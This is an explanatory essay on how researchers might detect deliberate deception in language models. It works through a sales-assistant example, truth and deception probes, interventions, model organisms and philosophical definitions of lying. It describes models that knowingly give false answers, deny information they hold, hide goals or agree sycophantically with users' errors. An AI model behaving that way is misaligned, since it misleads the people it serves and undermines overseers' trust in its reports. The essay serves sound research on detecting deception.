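# Representing the truth and the listener's belief as evidence of deliberate deception in language models

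## What would show that a language model meant to mislead?

A language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, one word or word fragment (a "token") at a time, how a passage will continue. Companies train these models to answer questions, write software and deal with customers, but the models sometimes give people false information. AI safety researchers worry most about falsehoods that involve what they call strategic deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define this as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome, and they distinguish it from error. Philosophers also usually define deception as intentional. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and it is controversial whether a language model can have one, so researchers have started to look for signs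 of intention in the model's internal computations.

Suppose a shop uses a language model as its sales assistant and has given it a product sheet that lists a battery life of six hours. A buyer asks, "It lasts ten hours, right?" and the model answers, "Yes."

Several processes could have produced that answer. The model may have made an error, picking up a figure from the wrong line of the sheet, so that ten hours was the best answer it had. It may have agreed out of habit, because training rewarded agreement with users (a tendency known as sycophancy). It may have been playing a part, say because the shop's instructions describe a salesman who never contradicts a customer. Or it may have answered "Yes" because the buyer would then keep believing the ten-hour figure and buy the device. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which a model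 wrongly assures a user that a supplement is backed by strong clinical evidence. Ignorance, trained agreement and an objective such as keeping the user engaged would all produce the same sentence.

Chance can also produce output that looks deliberately deceptive. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and many systems then pick the token at random, with better odds for higher scores. A model can therefore answer "Yes" even though it scored "No" higher. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives an extreme example: an imaginary machine that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit doing so. A quarter of the time, it trades and conceals the trade. This looks like a cover-up, but nothing in the machine selects the concealment for its effect on anyone.

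Someone with the product sheet can at least establish that the shop assistant's answer was false. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) call such an answer a contextual falsehood because it contradicts the text the model was given. They treat clear evidence in that text as sufficient to conclude that the model believed otherwise. This rule is sensible for labelling the 163,016 transcripts in their dataset but less reliable for a single sale, where the model may have misread the sheet.

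Other falsehoods leave no such trace. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so the same denial is a lie from that model and honest from the other. Without the models' written reasoning, even a careful reader of the transcripts could not tell which model is lying.

### The three-part pattern

One proposal for getting beyond the transcript is to look for three things together:

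1. The model encodes the truth (the battery lasts six hours).
2. The model encodes the listener's belief (the buyer thinks it lasts ten).
3. The model gives an output that creates or sustains a false belief ("Yes").

The listener is whoever receives the output, usually the user. To "encode" something means, roughly, that the model's internal numbers carry information about it.

If a model encodes the truth, its false answer should not be a mistake. If the model had arrived at six hours and still answered "Yes", it did not go wrong because it lacked the right answer. The forum series *Deception and Jailbreak Sequence* makes the same distinction. It counts a model that lacks the right answer as honest but untruthful, which is a failure of capability, and one that has the right answer but gives the wrong one as lying knowingly.

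The listener's belief matters because an attempt to mislead has to take some account of what the other person thinks. If a model outputs "ten hours" whatever the buyer asks and whatever the buyer already thinks, its falsehood has nothing to do with the buyer. A model with no trace of the buyer's belief therefore probably isn't trying to mislead the buyer. The output is also needed as evidence, because a model that only represents the truth and the buyer's belief hasn't yet done anything misleading.

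Shi and colleagues give the closest published statement of the pattern. They expect a strategically deceptive model to encode the correct answer, the recipient's beliefs and the value of misrepresenting the facts to the recipient. The three-part pattern leaves out this value. That makes the pattern easier to test because, as Smith and colleagues point out, it is very uncertain which drives, if any, to attribute to a language model. But it also removes the part closest to an intention.

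How much the omission costs becomes visible when one asks what each explanation of the "Yes" implies about the inside of the model.

| Explanation | Encodes six hours? | Encodes the buyer's belief? | Source of the "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | No | Possibly | Ten hours is the model's best answer |
| Habit of agreeing | Possibly | Possibly, or only the buyer's words | Training rewarded agreement |
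| Played role | Probably | Possibly | The answer fits the character |
| Attempt to mislead | Yes | Yes | The buyer will go on believing ten hours |

The pattern is fairly good evidence that a false statement was not a mistake. But a model that agrees out of habit can show all three parts of the pattern, and so can a model playing a salesman. Distinguishing these cases from deliberate deception requires tools for examining how the model uses the encoded information internally.

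### How researchers look inside a model

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record all the activations and change them, a degree of access no psychologist has to a human brain.

To interpret a model's activations, researchers usually train a probe, a small separate classifier that reads some property from them. The probe never receives the text. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

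A truth probe is trained to tell true statements from false ones. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained one on 800 true and 800 false statements. They used logistic regression, which combines weighted activations into a single score, and scored each new statement at its last token. They then prompted models to play historical figures. The models' assertions changed a great deal, but their internal representation of truth changed only a little, which is why the table has "probably" for the played role. For the shop assistant, a high score on "The battery lasts six hours" and a low score on "The battery lasts ten hours" would be evidence for the first part of the pattern. A deception probe works the same way but is trained on honest and deceptive responses.

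Researchers often report a probe's performance as an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1.0. On the two models with the identical denials, a probe by Hollinsworth and colleagues reached 0.995. The AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks responses, and a working alarm also needs a cut-off score. At the cut-off they used, the probe flagged 94% of the lying denials and 3% of the honest ones. This is a strong result, but Hollinsworth and colleagues set out to detect statements that a model believes to be false, and they explicitly leave deceptive intent aside.

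An AUROC is also only as reliable as the labels used to compute it, so researchers must already know which responses were deceptive. For this they train "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology. These are models deliberately given a known property, such as a hidden goal, so that researchers can test detection methods on them.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) note in *Did you lie?* that a model that has learned to claim that the sky is green may not be lying, because it might have come to believe the claim or might produce the sentence as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. They then trained thirteen of their own and checked the beliefs in the models' written reasoning. One had learned to treat the user as a woman. It used feminine word forms when translating the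 user's sentence into French, but when the user asked, it denied having any information about their gender. There is good reason to say that the model had this information, because it acted on it in the translation.

The remaining tool is intervention, which means changing only one aspect of the input or the activations and checking whether the output changes. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, gives an example close to the buyer's question. Twelve models had an internal signal that a statement was wrong, both when they judged the statement on its own and when a user pressed them to agree with it. The signal passed through a small set of attention heads, which are components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. When Pandey switched these heads off in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, its rate of agreement with users' errors rose from 28% to 81%.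 Its accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%, so the heads mattered for resisting the user's pressure but not for assessing the claim.

### Information that is present, readable or used

Evidence that a model "encodes" something varies widely in strength. The weakest evidence shows only that the information is present, meaning that the activations would differ in some way if the fact were different. In the battery example, this is almost no help in showing that the model meant to mislead. The product sheet and the buyer's question are both part of the model's input, so "six" and "ten" will affect the activations whatever the model does next.

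A successful probe supports a stronger claim, that the information can be read out. Information may be present but so tangled that no simple classifier can extract it, so *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses a measure of usable information. The researchers wanted to avoid crediting a probe for something trivial. Much of a probe's success at identifying parts of speech may come from the identity of the word, so they measured what the activations add to that.

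*Beyond Decodability* (2026) similarly warns that a probe can succeed by detecting a property that merely accompanies the one of interest. A probe for the buyer's belief, for example, might respond only to the words "ten hours". One could test this with a buyer who writes, "My brother thinks it lasts ten hours, but I have read the sheet." This buyer mentions ten hours but doesn't believe it, so if the score stays the same, the probe is responding to the words rather than the belief.

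The strongest claim is that the model uses the information its activations carry. *Representation in large language models* (2025) reports the philosopher Harding's criterion that activations represent something only if the system uses the information they carry to perform its task. Herrmann and Levinstein give four conditions for a belief-like state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) also treats use as part of what separates a belief from a state that just happens to carry information.

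A probe can find information in a part of a model where the model does not need it, at least in small networks. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer text models on nested brackets such as ([{}]), where the model has to close each bracket in the right order. A probe could estimate how deeply nested a position was, but erasing the part of the activations that the probe relied on did not lower performance on the harder tasks. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket to its partner, cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. Further interventions suggested that depth helps to set up that link at an earlier step, so the safe conclusion is that the model did not need the information at the place where the probe found it.

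A probe can also miss information that a model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image model that counts objects. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. In the middle layers, a probe could read little about the total count from the activations at an object's position, but copying those activations could change the model's answer from one to two. In the final layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations did not change the answer. Although this was an image model rather than a language model, the result means that a probe's findings alone can neither establish nor rule out that a model meant to mislead.

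The evidence for deception itself is weaker. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) compared a model that has the right answer but lies when a trigger appears with one that had learned wrong answers, and found that their activations differ even when they give the same wrong answer. A probe could detect a "deception direction" in the activations with an AUROC of 0.933. But adding this direction during honest answers produced gibberish instead of lies in all eight attempts, and subtracting it from deceptive answers failed to restore the truth in another eight. These failures don't rule out that the model uses the direction to lie, because sixteen attempts are few and a crude intervention can fail even when the model does use the information. Nobody has established what role the direction plays.

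### The honest correction

Suppose the shop assistant had answered, "No, it lasts six hours, not ten." To produce this correction, the model must encode both the true battery life and the buyer's mistake. A helpful version, such as "You may be thinking of the larger model," arguably requires a fuller representation of the buyer's beliefs than the bare "Yes" does.

The first two parts of the pattern are therefore the same in an honest assistant and a deceptive one. Only the output differs, and reading it requires no probe. Pandey's intervention suggests that the internal signal of a user's error can favour honesty, since silencing the heads that carry it increased agreement with the user. Finding the truth and the buyer's belief inside the model shows that it had what it needed either to deceive the buyer or to help them.

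Evidence that a model meant to mislead would have to show that the buyer's belief played a part in selecting the "Yes". Smith and colleagues illustrate the kind of test this requires with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to influence what its owner believes, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. One way to find out is to watch what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. The equivalent test for the shop assistant keeps the product sheet the same and changes the buyer, for example to one who has the sheet open and is about to check the figure. A model that meant to mislead would have little reason to tell that buyer "Yes", while one that agrees out of habit would probably still say it.

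## Which beliefs and aims do definitions of lying and deception require?

Anyone who concludes that the shop assistant meant to mislead the buyer attributes beliefs and an aim to it. Philosophers have argued for a long time about which beliefs and aims make someone a liar or a deceiver, and no definition of lying has universal support. The most widely accepted one, according to Mahon's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions:

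1. The speaker makes a statement.
2. The speaker believes the statement is false.
3. The speaker addresses it to another person.
4. The speaker intends that person to believe it.

All four conditions depend on the speaker's mental state, even the condition that the speaker makes a statement. On a common account, which Mahon quotes, a speaker who states something believes that the words have a standard meaning and intends the listener to recognise that meaning. A model would therefore need to represent what its "Yes" will convey to the buyer. Williams and colleagues note that it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models can make statements in this sense.

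The condition that the speaker believes the statement false is easier to apply to a model. The model has to encode that the battery does not last ten hours, which is the first part of the three-part pattern. To address another person, it has to represent its output as going to someone who can understand it and form beliefs from it. On this definition, nobody can lie to a listener they take to be a robot, so a model that treats a conversation as an automated test could not be lying. Finally, to intend the buyer to believe the statement, the model needs a state that steers its output towards that belief, and the three-part pattern does not include one.

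Deception is traditionally defined as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, while knowing or believing that it is false. This doesn't require a statement, so an unmarried man can deceive people by wearing a wedding ring. Unlike a lie, which is still a lie if nobody believes it, deception has to succeed, and a person whose trick fails has only tried to deceive. Whether the shop assistant deceived the buyer therefore depends partly on the buyer, and evidence from inside the model could show at most an attempt.

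### Lies that do not deceive, and truths that do

In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards question a prisoner about where his comrade Gris is hiding. The prisoner believes that Gris is with his cousins but tells the guards that Gris is in the cemetery. By coincidence, Gris is there, and the guards arrest him. On the traditional definition, the prisoner lied, because he believed his statement was false and wanted the guards to believe it. But he did not deceive them about where Gris was, because what they came to believe was true.

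The same thing could happen in the shop if the product sheet contained a misprint and the battery really lasted ten hours. A model that encodes six hours and answers "Yes" to mislead the buyer would be lying, even though its answer is true. A researcher who timed a real battery would label the answer honest. To label lies correctly, researchers have to know what the model takes to be true, which may differ from the facts. The three-part pattern would miss this lie too, because it requires an output that leaves the listener with a false belief.

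Deception without lying is more common. In an example Mahon reports, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She replies that the former boyfriend has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. He has, but she went on a date with him the night before. Her reply is not a lie, because it is true, but she chose it because it suggests something false. Philosophers call such a misleading truth a palter. The shop assistant could palter by answering, "The manufacturer advertises ten hours." A truth probe would not flag that sentence. To choose it for its effect, the model would have to represent what the buyer will infer beyond the literal meaning.

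In a double bluff, the speaker relies on the listener's distrust. Mahon retells a joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Pavel truthfully says that he is going to Pinsk, hoping the suspicious Trofim will conclude that Pavel is really going to Minsk. If Trofim believes this, Pavel has deceived him with a true answer. A model could attempt this only if it represented the buyer's opinion of the assistant as well as of the battery.

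The false belief may even be about the speaker. A crime boss tells a henchman, whom he suspects of being a police informant, that his organisation has no informants. He doesn't expect the henchman to believe this, but he wants him to think that the boss believes it. Although the boss is trying to deceive, he isn't lying on the traditional definition, because he doesn't intend the henchman to believe the statement itself. Some philosophers have widened the definition to include such cases, and Fallis (2010) argues in *Lying and Deception* that the traditional definition is inadequate even for lies that are meant to deceive. In research on models, a probe for the buyer's belief about the battery could therefore target the wrong belief.

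### Must a liar intend to deceive?

In Mahon's view, the most important objection to the traditional definition is that people can lie without intending to deceive. The philosopher Thomas Carson describes a student who has cheated in an examination. The dean knows this but punishes only students who admit to cheating, so the student denies it, without wanting the dean to believe the denial. Carson also describes a witness who gives false testimony out of fear of the defendant, but expects nobody to believe it because the evidence against the defendant is so strong. Many philosophers call both statements bald-faced lies.

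Under Carson's own definition, a liar need not intend to deceive but must "warrant" a statement, or promise that it is true, without believing it. But Carson also holds that it makes no sense to guarantee a statement without inviting others to believe it. As Mahon points out, the student and the dean both know that the denial is false, so it is hard to see how the student could be guaranteeing it.

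Andreas Stokke's definition avoids this problem by appealing to the common ground of a conversation, which is roughly what all the participants accept for the purpose of the conversation and believe the others accept too. On this definition, someone lies by saying something they believe to be false and thereby proposing that it become common ground. It is enough for a lie that the student wants the conversation to go on as if no cheating had happened, whatever either person privately thinks.

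Critics reply that the notion of common ground is either too weak or too strong. Two guests at a party may use "the man drinking a martini" to pick someone out, even though both know that his glass contains something else. If this counts as common ground, then a speaker can propose something for the common ground just to keep up a pretence, without asserting it. If common ground requires a more serious kind of acceptance, it is no longer clear that the student seeks it from the dean. Other philosophers defend the link between lying and deception by arguing that the student and the witness do intend to deceive, or at least to conceal something.

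The dispute affects what a lie detector has to measure. Suppose the shop has forbidden its model to contradict the advertised ten hours, and the buyer with the product sheet open reads out the six-hour figure. The model encodes the same figure but still answers, "It lasts ten hours." If models can assert things at all, this is a lie on Stokke's view. On the traditional view, it is a lie only if the model intended the buyer to believe it. Detecting lies as Stokke defines them therefore doesn't require the second part of the three-part pattern. The probe by Hollinsworth and colleagues, which ignores intent, comes close to detecting lies in this sense.

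Stokke's definition is about lying, but a deceiver still has to cause or maintain a false belief in someone. Whether the shop assistant meant to mislead the buyer is a question about deception, so the second part of the pattern, which concerns the listener's belief, is relevant whichever side is right about bald-faced lies.

### Keeping a false belief alive, and having no belief at all

On a strict reading of the traditional definition, the original "Yes" is not deception, because the buyer already thought the battery lasted ten hours and the model caused no new false belief. Mahon calls this the most common objection to the definition. Carson answers it by including cases in which the deceiver intentionally causes someone to persist in a false belief. For such cases, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed asking whether the person would have given up the belief if the deceiver had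 not acted. The buyer was checking the figure, so an honest "No" would probably have corrected the mistake. For the same reason, the three-part pattern includes an output that "sustains" a false belief.

Chisholm and Feehan also count keeping someone from acquiring a true belief, or silently letting a mistake stand, as deception. Mahon doubts that leaving someone ignorant is deception, since being ignorant is not the same as being mistaken. A sales assistant that says nothing about battery life to a buyer who is mistaken about it is harder to classify, and a method that examines outputs is likely to overlook the omission.

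Another of Carson's amendments is that deceivers need not believe their claim is false, as long as they do not believe it is true. In one example, Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but he convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. Carson counts this as deception because Michael intentionally caused a false belief that he did not hold himself. Mahon does not find the example compelling, but many people would probably feel that Gertrude has been deceived.

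This amendment is a problem for the three-part pattern. The shop might never have given the model a product sheet, leaving it with no figure for the battery life. The model might still say "ten hours" because a buyer who believes this is more likely to buy. A truth probe would find no correct answer in the model, and a researcher following the pattern would classify the falsehood as an error. On Carson's view it could be deception, because the model only has to lack a belief in what it says, not encode the truth. This lack of belief is difficult to show with a probe, since an undecided score could mean either that the model has no belief or that the probe cannot detect it.

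### Definitions that leave the mind out

Because it is disputed whether models have beliefs and intentions, many researchers define AI deception by its effects. Shkolnikov reports that Park and colleagues define it as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their definition does not require the system to have beliefs or goals, and it includes bluffing in poker, sycophancy and people's use of AI to write fraudulent messages. Shkolnikov considers this definition useful for sorting risks but too coarse to explain why a model misled someone. A model may repeat a popular misconception because its training data contained it, and when someone uses a model for fraud, the aim to deceive may be entirely that person's.

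Christian Tarsney calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move the listener further from what she would believe under "semi-ideal conditions", meaning with all the relevant information and enough time to think about it. This definition has the advantage of covering misleading truths. Leonard Dung instead defines a minimal capability for deception, which a system has if it can cause false beliefs through behaviour that occurs because those beliefs serve its goals. Dung attributes goals to a system only in the thin sense that doing so helps explain and predict what it does.

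Other definitions of this kind come from research on animals, where scientists face the same uncertainty about intentions. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, adapted one to test 18 language models in two-player games. The model chose a move and sent the other player a message. A message that misreported the move counted as deception only if the model would gain from the other player believing it. The same false message did not count in a game where every outcome scored zero. This definition therefore relies on the scoring rules given to the model instead of an aim inside it.

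It is difficult to keep beliefs out of such definitions completely. The definition in *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out intention. It requires that the listener form a belief and act reasonably on it, and that this at least potentially benefit the system. The listener's belief must also differ from the system's own, though it may be true. Sartre's prisoner would meet these conditions, because the guards' belief about Gris differed from his, they acted on it, and he went free. The definition therefore counts as deception a case that the traditional one excludes, and applying it requires some idea of what the system believes.

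A definition of deception can also require belief and intention but define both by behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) does this with causal games, which are diagrams of how players' choices affect one another. One player deceives another by intentionally causing the second player's decision while that player has a false belief that the deceiver does not share. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses the same definition and treats accepting a claim as acting as though it were true.

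Under the causal-game definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed. For example, a defender knows whether its own forces are weak or strong, and an attacker will attack only if the defender retreats. The defender never retreats, even when it is weak, so the attacker wrongly takes it to be strong. If the attacker were certain to hold back whatever the defender did, the defender would switch to the honest policy and retreat whenever it was weak. Preventing the attack was therefore its reason for bluffing. Similarly, if the model in the shop would tell the truth when the buyer was certain to go on believing in the ten hours anyway, then keeping the buyer mistaken was its reason for falsely answering "Yes".

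### Putting beliefs and desires back in

A 2026 draft by the philosopher Thormann, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, defines deception in terms of beliefs and desires, which the behavioural definitions leave out. It requires so little for a system to have beliefs and desires that even a simple machine can qualify. (Thormann signed an extended abstract of the same paper as Tom-Felix Berger.)

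Write B(p) for a belief-like state that p is the case, and D(q) for a desire-like state that q be the case. Thormann requires two things of them:

- B(p) and D(q) together have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true.
- The states can vary separately. If the system had a sufficiently different belief with the same desire, or a sufficiently different desire with the same belief, it would behave differently.

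A thermostat passes this test because it switches the heating on based on a measured temperature and a target temperature, and either can change without the other. An animal's alarm call may fail the test if it always triggers the same flight, because the information that a predator is near is then not separate from the push to run away. Thormann uses "function" to mean that the state exists because its effects were useful in training, or because a designer put it there for those effects. A state can fail to perform its function, so the system can also have false beliefs in this sense.

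With these states, Thormann says that a system strategically deceives a listener about a claim p if and only if:

1. p is false, and the system's behaviour causes the listener to believe p or prevents the listener from coming to believe the opposite.
2. The system has a belief-like state that p is false.
3. The behaviour results from two further states:
   - a desire-like state that the listener believe p, or at least not believe the opposite;
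   - a belief-like state that this behaviour will make the listener believe p.

Park and colleagues and Tarsney require something like a false belief in the listener, but no belief or desire in the system. Dung also requires the system to have a goal that the false belief serves, but it can be any goal. Thormann requires the system's desire to be about the listener's belief itself. This excludes reflexive deception, such as an opossum that plays dead whenever it feels threatened. Smith and colleagues likewise distinguish such conditioned responses from tactical deception, in which someone acts because of the effect on another's mind, as a poker player does when bluffing. They think a model trained to give wrong answers to any user called Alice is probably showing a conditioned response.

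Thormann tests the definitions on a human case and a machine case. In the human case, Mary's phone shows the wrong date on a Monday, and she tells her friend John that they must hurry to their Tuesday seminar. John makes fun of her for not knowing the days of the week. Mary hates this, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe that it is Tuesday.

Most people would say that Mary made a mistake, but her statement is deceptive on Tarsney's definition because John has ended up further from what he would believe with full information. It also satisfies Dung's definition, because she caused a false belief and did so because it served her goal of not being mocked. Park and colleagues' definition might exclude her, since she did nothing systematic. She isn't deceiving John on Thormann's definition. She wants him to believe that it is Tuesday and expects the phone to convince him, but she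 doesn't believe that the claim is false. Her case also shows that wanting to influence someone's beliefs is innocent by itself, since everyone who argues sincerely for a conclusion wants to do that.

In the machine case, a model's training data includes forum posts claiming that an official seahorse emoji exists. There is no such emoji, but the model represents the claim as true, just as it represents Paris as the capital of France. When a user asks about the emoji, the model says it exists. The user asks for a source, and the model links to one of the posts, so the user stays convinced. The answer is again deceptive under Tarsney's definition. It is also deceptive under Dung's if the model has the goal of pleasing users and giving sources serves that goal. It is not deceptive under Thormann's, because it matches what the model represents as true.

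These cases are a good argument against using the behavioural definitions to identify strategic deception. They are weaker as criticism of Tarsney and Dung, because neither set out to define strategic deception. Thormann acknowledges this and adds that Dung agrees that beliefs matter more than goals in systems that have beliefs. Tarsney also has a sound reason for leaving mental states out of his definition, since a system that can talk people into buying a harmful product is dangerous whatever happens inside it. But as Williams and colleagues point out, researchers who want to detect deception from activations cannot use a definition that ignores the system's internal states.

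In the seahorse example, Thormann also stipulates that the model represents the emoji as real. What a model represents is usually the hardest thing to establish, and for an actual model, someone would have to show it before using the definition to distinguish an error from a deception.

### The missing desire

Thormann's definition makes it possible to say exactly how much of strategic deception the three-part pattern covers.

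| What strategic deception requires | In the shop | What the three-part pattern supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour leaves the listener with a false belief | The buyer goes on believing in ten hours | The misleading output |
| A belief-like state that the claim is false | The model represents the battery life as six hours | This state, if the model uses the encoded information as a belief |
| A desire-like state that the listener believe the claim | Something steers the answer towards keeping the buyer mistaken | Nothing |
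| A belief-like state that the behaviour will have this effect | The model represents that "Yes" will keep the buyer mistaken | Only the buyer's present belief |

The last row is easy to overlook. A model could encode that the buyer believes the figure is ten hours without encoding how the answer "Yes" will affect that belief. Thormann therefore proposes looking for representations of how a model's own output affects the listener's beliefs. But a model that correctly predicts the effect of its answer may not necessarily be aiming for that effect. The honest assistant who says "No, six hours" may have predicted the effect of each answer as well as a deceptive one would.

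The beliefs and action in the three-part pattern are not enough to identify the missing desire. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two supports a guess about the third. This often works with animals, because hunger and fear are safe guesses about what moves them. But several desires would fit the three-part pattern, including a desire to please the buyer, in which case the false belief is only a side effect. Thormann likewise holds that sycophancy need not involve any desire about what users believe.

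Even a more accurate probe for the buyer's belief would not settle whether the model intends the buyer to hold it. Williams and colleagues distinguish a proposition from a system's attitude to it. Believing that the house is on fire is very different from intending to set it on fire, although both involve the same proposition. Similarly, "the buyer thinks it lasts ten hours" could be information about the buyer or a result that the model is steering towards. A probe that responds only to the content would give the same reading in both cases.

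The best evidence Thormann found for a desire-like state is a 2024 experiment by Yang, Sun and Buzsaki. They instructed models to respond honestly or to lie about true and false statements, and all four combinations produced distinguishable activations. In models capable of lying, the activations for true and false statements swapped places in the final layers when the instruction was to lie. When the researchers replaced these activations with the ones from honest runs, the models responded honestly. Something in the final layers therefore helped to cause the lies, and it was separate from the model's representation of whether the statement was true. But a state that means roughly "give the opposite answer" would explain these results equally well. The experiment doesn't tie the state to an effect on a listener, and Thormann regards the question of whether models have a desire-like state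 as open.

When a model is instructed to lie, the aim that the state would represent may come from someone else. For example, if the shop tells its assistant to keep buyers believing in the ten hours, the aim comes from the shop. Shkolnikov counts this as deceit if the system intends to mislead and to achieve an objective, even one that somebody else gave it. He compares such a system to a person who reads out a misleading script. The listener may well be deceived, but the strategy came from the script's author. Thormann's desire-like states do not have to originate in the system either. On both accounts, a model that plays a dishonest salesman could be deceiving strategically. Smith and colleagues are less sure, because the model may be following an instruction to play a character without intending to create a false belief.

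### Does an intention need a readable counterpart?

Evidence of a desire-like state might be missing because the model has no such state, or because probes can't find that kind of thing. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) takes the second possibility seriously. (Smith is also the first author of the paper on evaluating deception detectors.) People attribute beliefs and desires to a system to help predict what it will do, whereas probes and interventions show how it computes its output. Angelou and Smith argue that these are different levels of description, and that we shouldn't assume each item at one level corresponds to an item at the other.

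Researchers can sometimes read a model's decision from a single internal variable. For example, they have found a "refusal direction" in models' activations that reliably triggers refusals. Angelou and Smith call this a simple correspondence. Their counterexample is a chess program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. The program may in some sense know that one move is better than another, but this knowledge is spread over the whole search, not contained in any single fact about the program. Smith and colleagues add an extreme case, a program that looks up every reply in a vast stored table. Some of its replies might look like strategic deception, but the way the entries are stored would show no common pattern, so a classifier trained on the program's internals could not use known lies to predict new ones.

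If a model's intentions work like this, looking for an intention in its activations may be a mistake of the kind the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. The university is the way these parts are organised, so there is no further building to see.

How serious this problem is depends on what counts as a belief or desire. Some philosophers hold that a belief must be an internal representation of what is believed. Smith and colleagues take a more liberal view, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it predicts the system's behaviour. An internal representation might then be enough for a belief, but it would not be necessary. Thormann's definition refers to internal states, but he says it could also be stated in this more liberal way. On the liberal view, failing to find a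 desire-like state does not rule out deception. A researcher would have to rely instead on how the model's behaviour changes with the situation, which is also the basis of the causal-game definition of intention.

In the discussion below Angelou and Smith's post, a reader objected that "category mistake" is too strong a term. The reader argued that even the chess program's choices come from some algorithm, and that in the worst case the relevant part of a model is the whole network. Narrowing it down at all would then be progress, even if researchers learned only that an intention depends on half of the network. Smith replied that the disagreement was small. He said some intentional states may well have convenient counterparts in the network, but researchers should not plan as if all of them did. He also conceded that a probe trained on labelled examples may not need a theory of how intentional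 descriptions connect to the network's internals. However, the probe's labels still depend on a judgement about what the model believed, which is itself an intentional description.

Angelou and Smith themselves recommend splitting strategic deception into simpler capabilities, such as modelling the world, modelling the user and pursuing long-term goals, and looking for each separately. The three-part pattern does this only for the parts most likely to have simple correspondences. The objection is therefore a more serious problem for any attempt to complete the pattern than for the pattern as it stands.

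The same reader suggested that the goal might not be needed. If a model's beliefs about facts do have simple correspondences, a detector could flag every output that contradicts what the model believes. It would catch all intentional lies, which the reader thought included strategic deception. Smith disagreed that strategic deception is a kind of intentional lying, because someone who says whatever the listener wants to hear, without caring whether it is true, is not lying but may still be deceiving. Michael at the bridge is an example. The detector would also miss statements that are true but misleading.

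Smith also doubted the starting assumption that a model's beliefs have simple internal counterparts. Even if the belief that Paris is in France has one, the belief that a safeguard is adequate, or that a program has no security flaws, may not. A belief about the battery life on a product sheet is more like the one about Paris, so it should be among the easier beliefs to find.

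## How can we tell that a model held the correct answer when it gave a false one?

To find out whether a model encodes the right answer, researchers usually train a truth probe. They build one in four steps:

1. Collect statements whose truth nobody disputes, and label each one true or false.
2. Run every statement through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer and token.
3. Train a simple classifier to predict the labels from the activations.
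4. Test the classifier on statements it has not seen.

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who built one of the first truth probes in 2023, compiled 6,084 statements on six subjects. About half were true, such as "Scandium has the atomic number of 21", and the rest were false, such as "Rome is the name of a country".

Researchers usually take the activations from the end of the sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain that information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the first words cannot encode whether the whole sentence is true. Choosing the layer is harder. Some researchers use the layer where the activations for true and false statements are furthest apart relative to their spread, and others try every layer.

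The classifier is typically a logistic regression. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write it as

p(true | h) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the list of activations for one statement (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small Meta model), and μ is the average of these lists over all the training statements. The probe subtracts μ from h, multiplies each resulting number by the matching weight in the list w, and adds up the products. The function σ turns this sum into a number between 0 and 1, so that a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the weights until true statements score close to 1 and false ones close to 0. Researchers call w the truth direction, and one can picture it as an arrow in the space of possible activations.

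Azaria and Mitchell trained their probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, since a probe that had only learned facts about cities would do poorly on animals. The probes were right 71% to 83% of the time.

### The trouble with "not"

Early truth probes did poorly on negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe on a larger model, where it classified about 82% of scientific facts correctly. On negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the positive versions of the same facts and negated sentences about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

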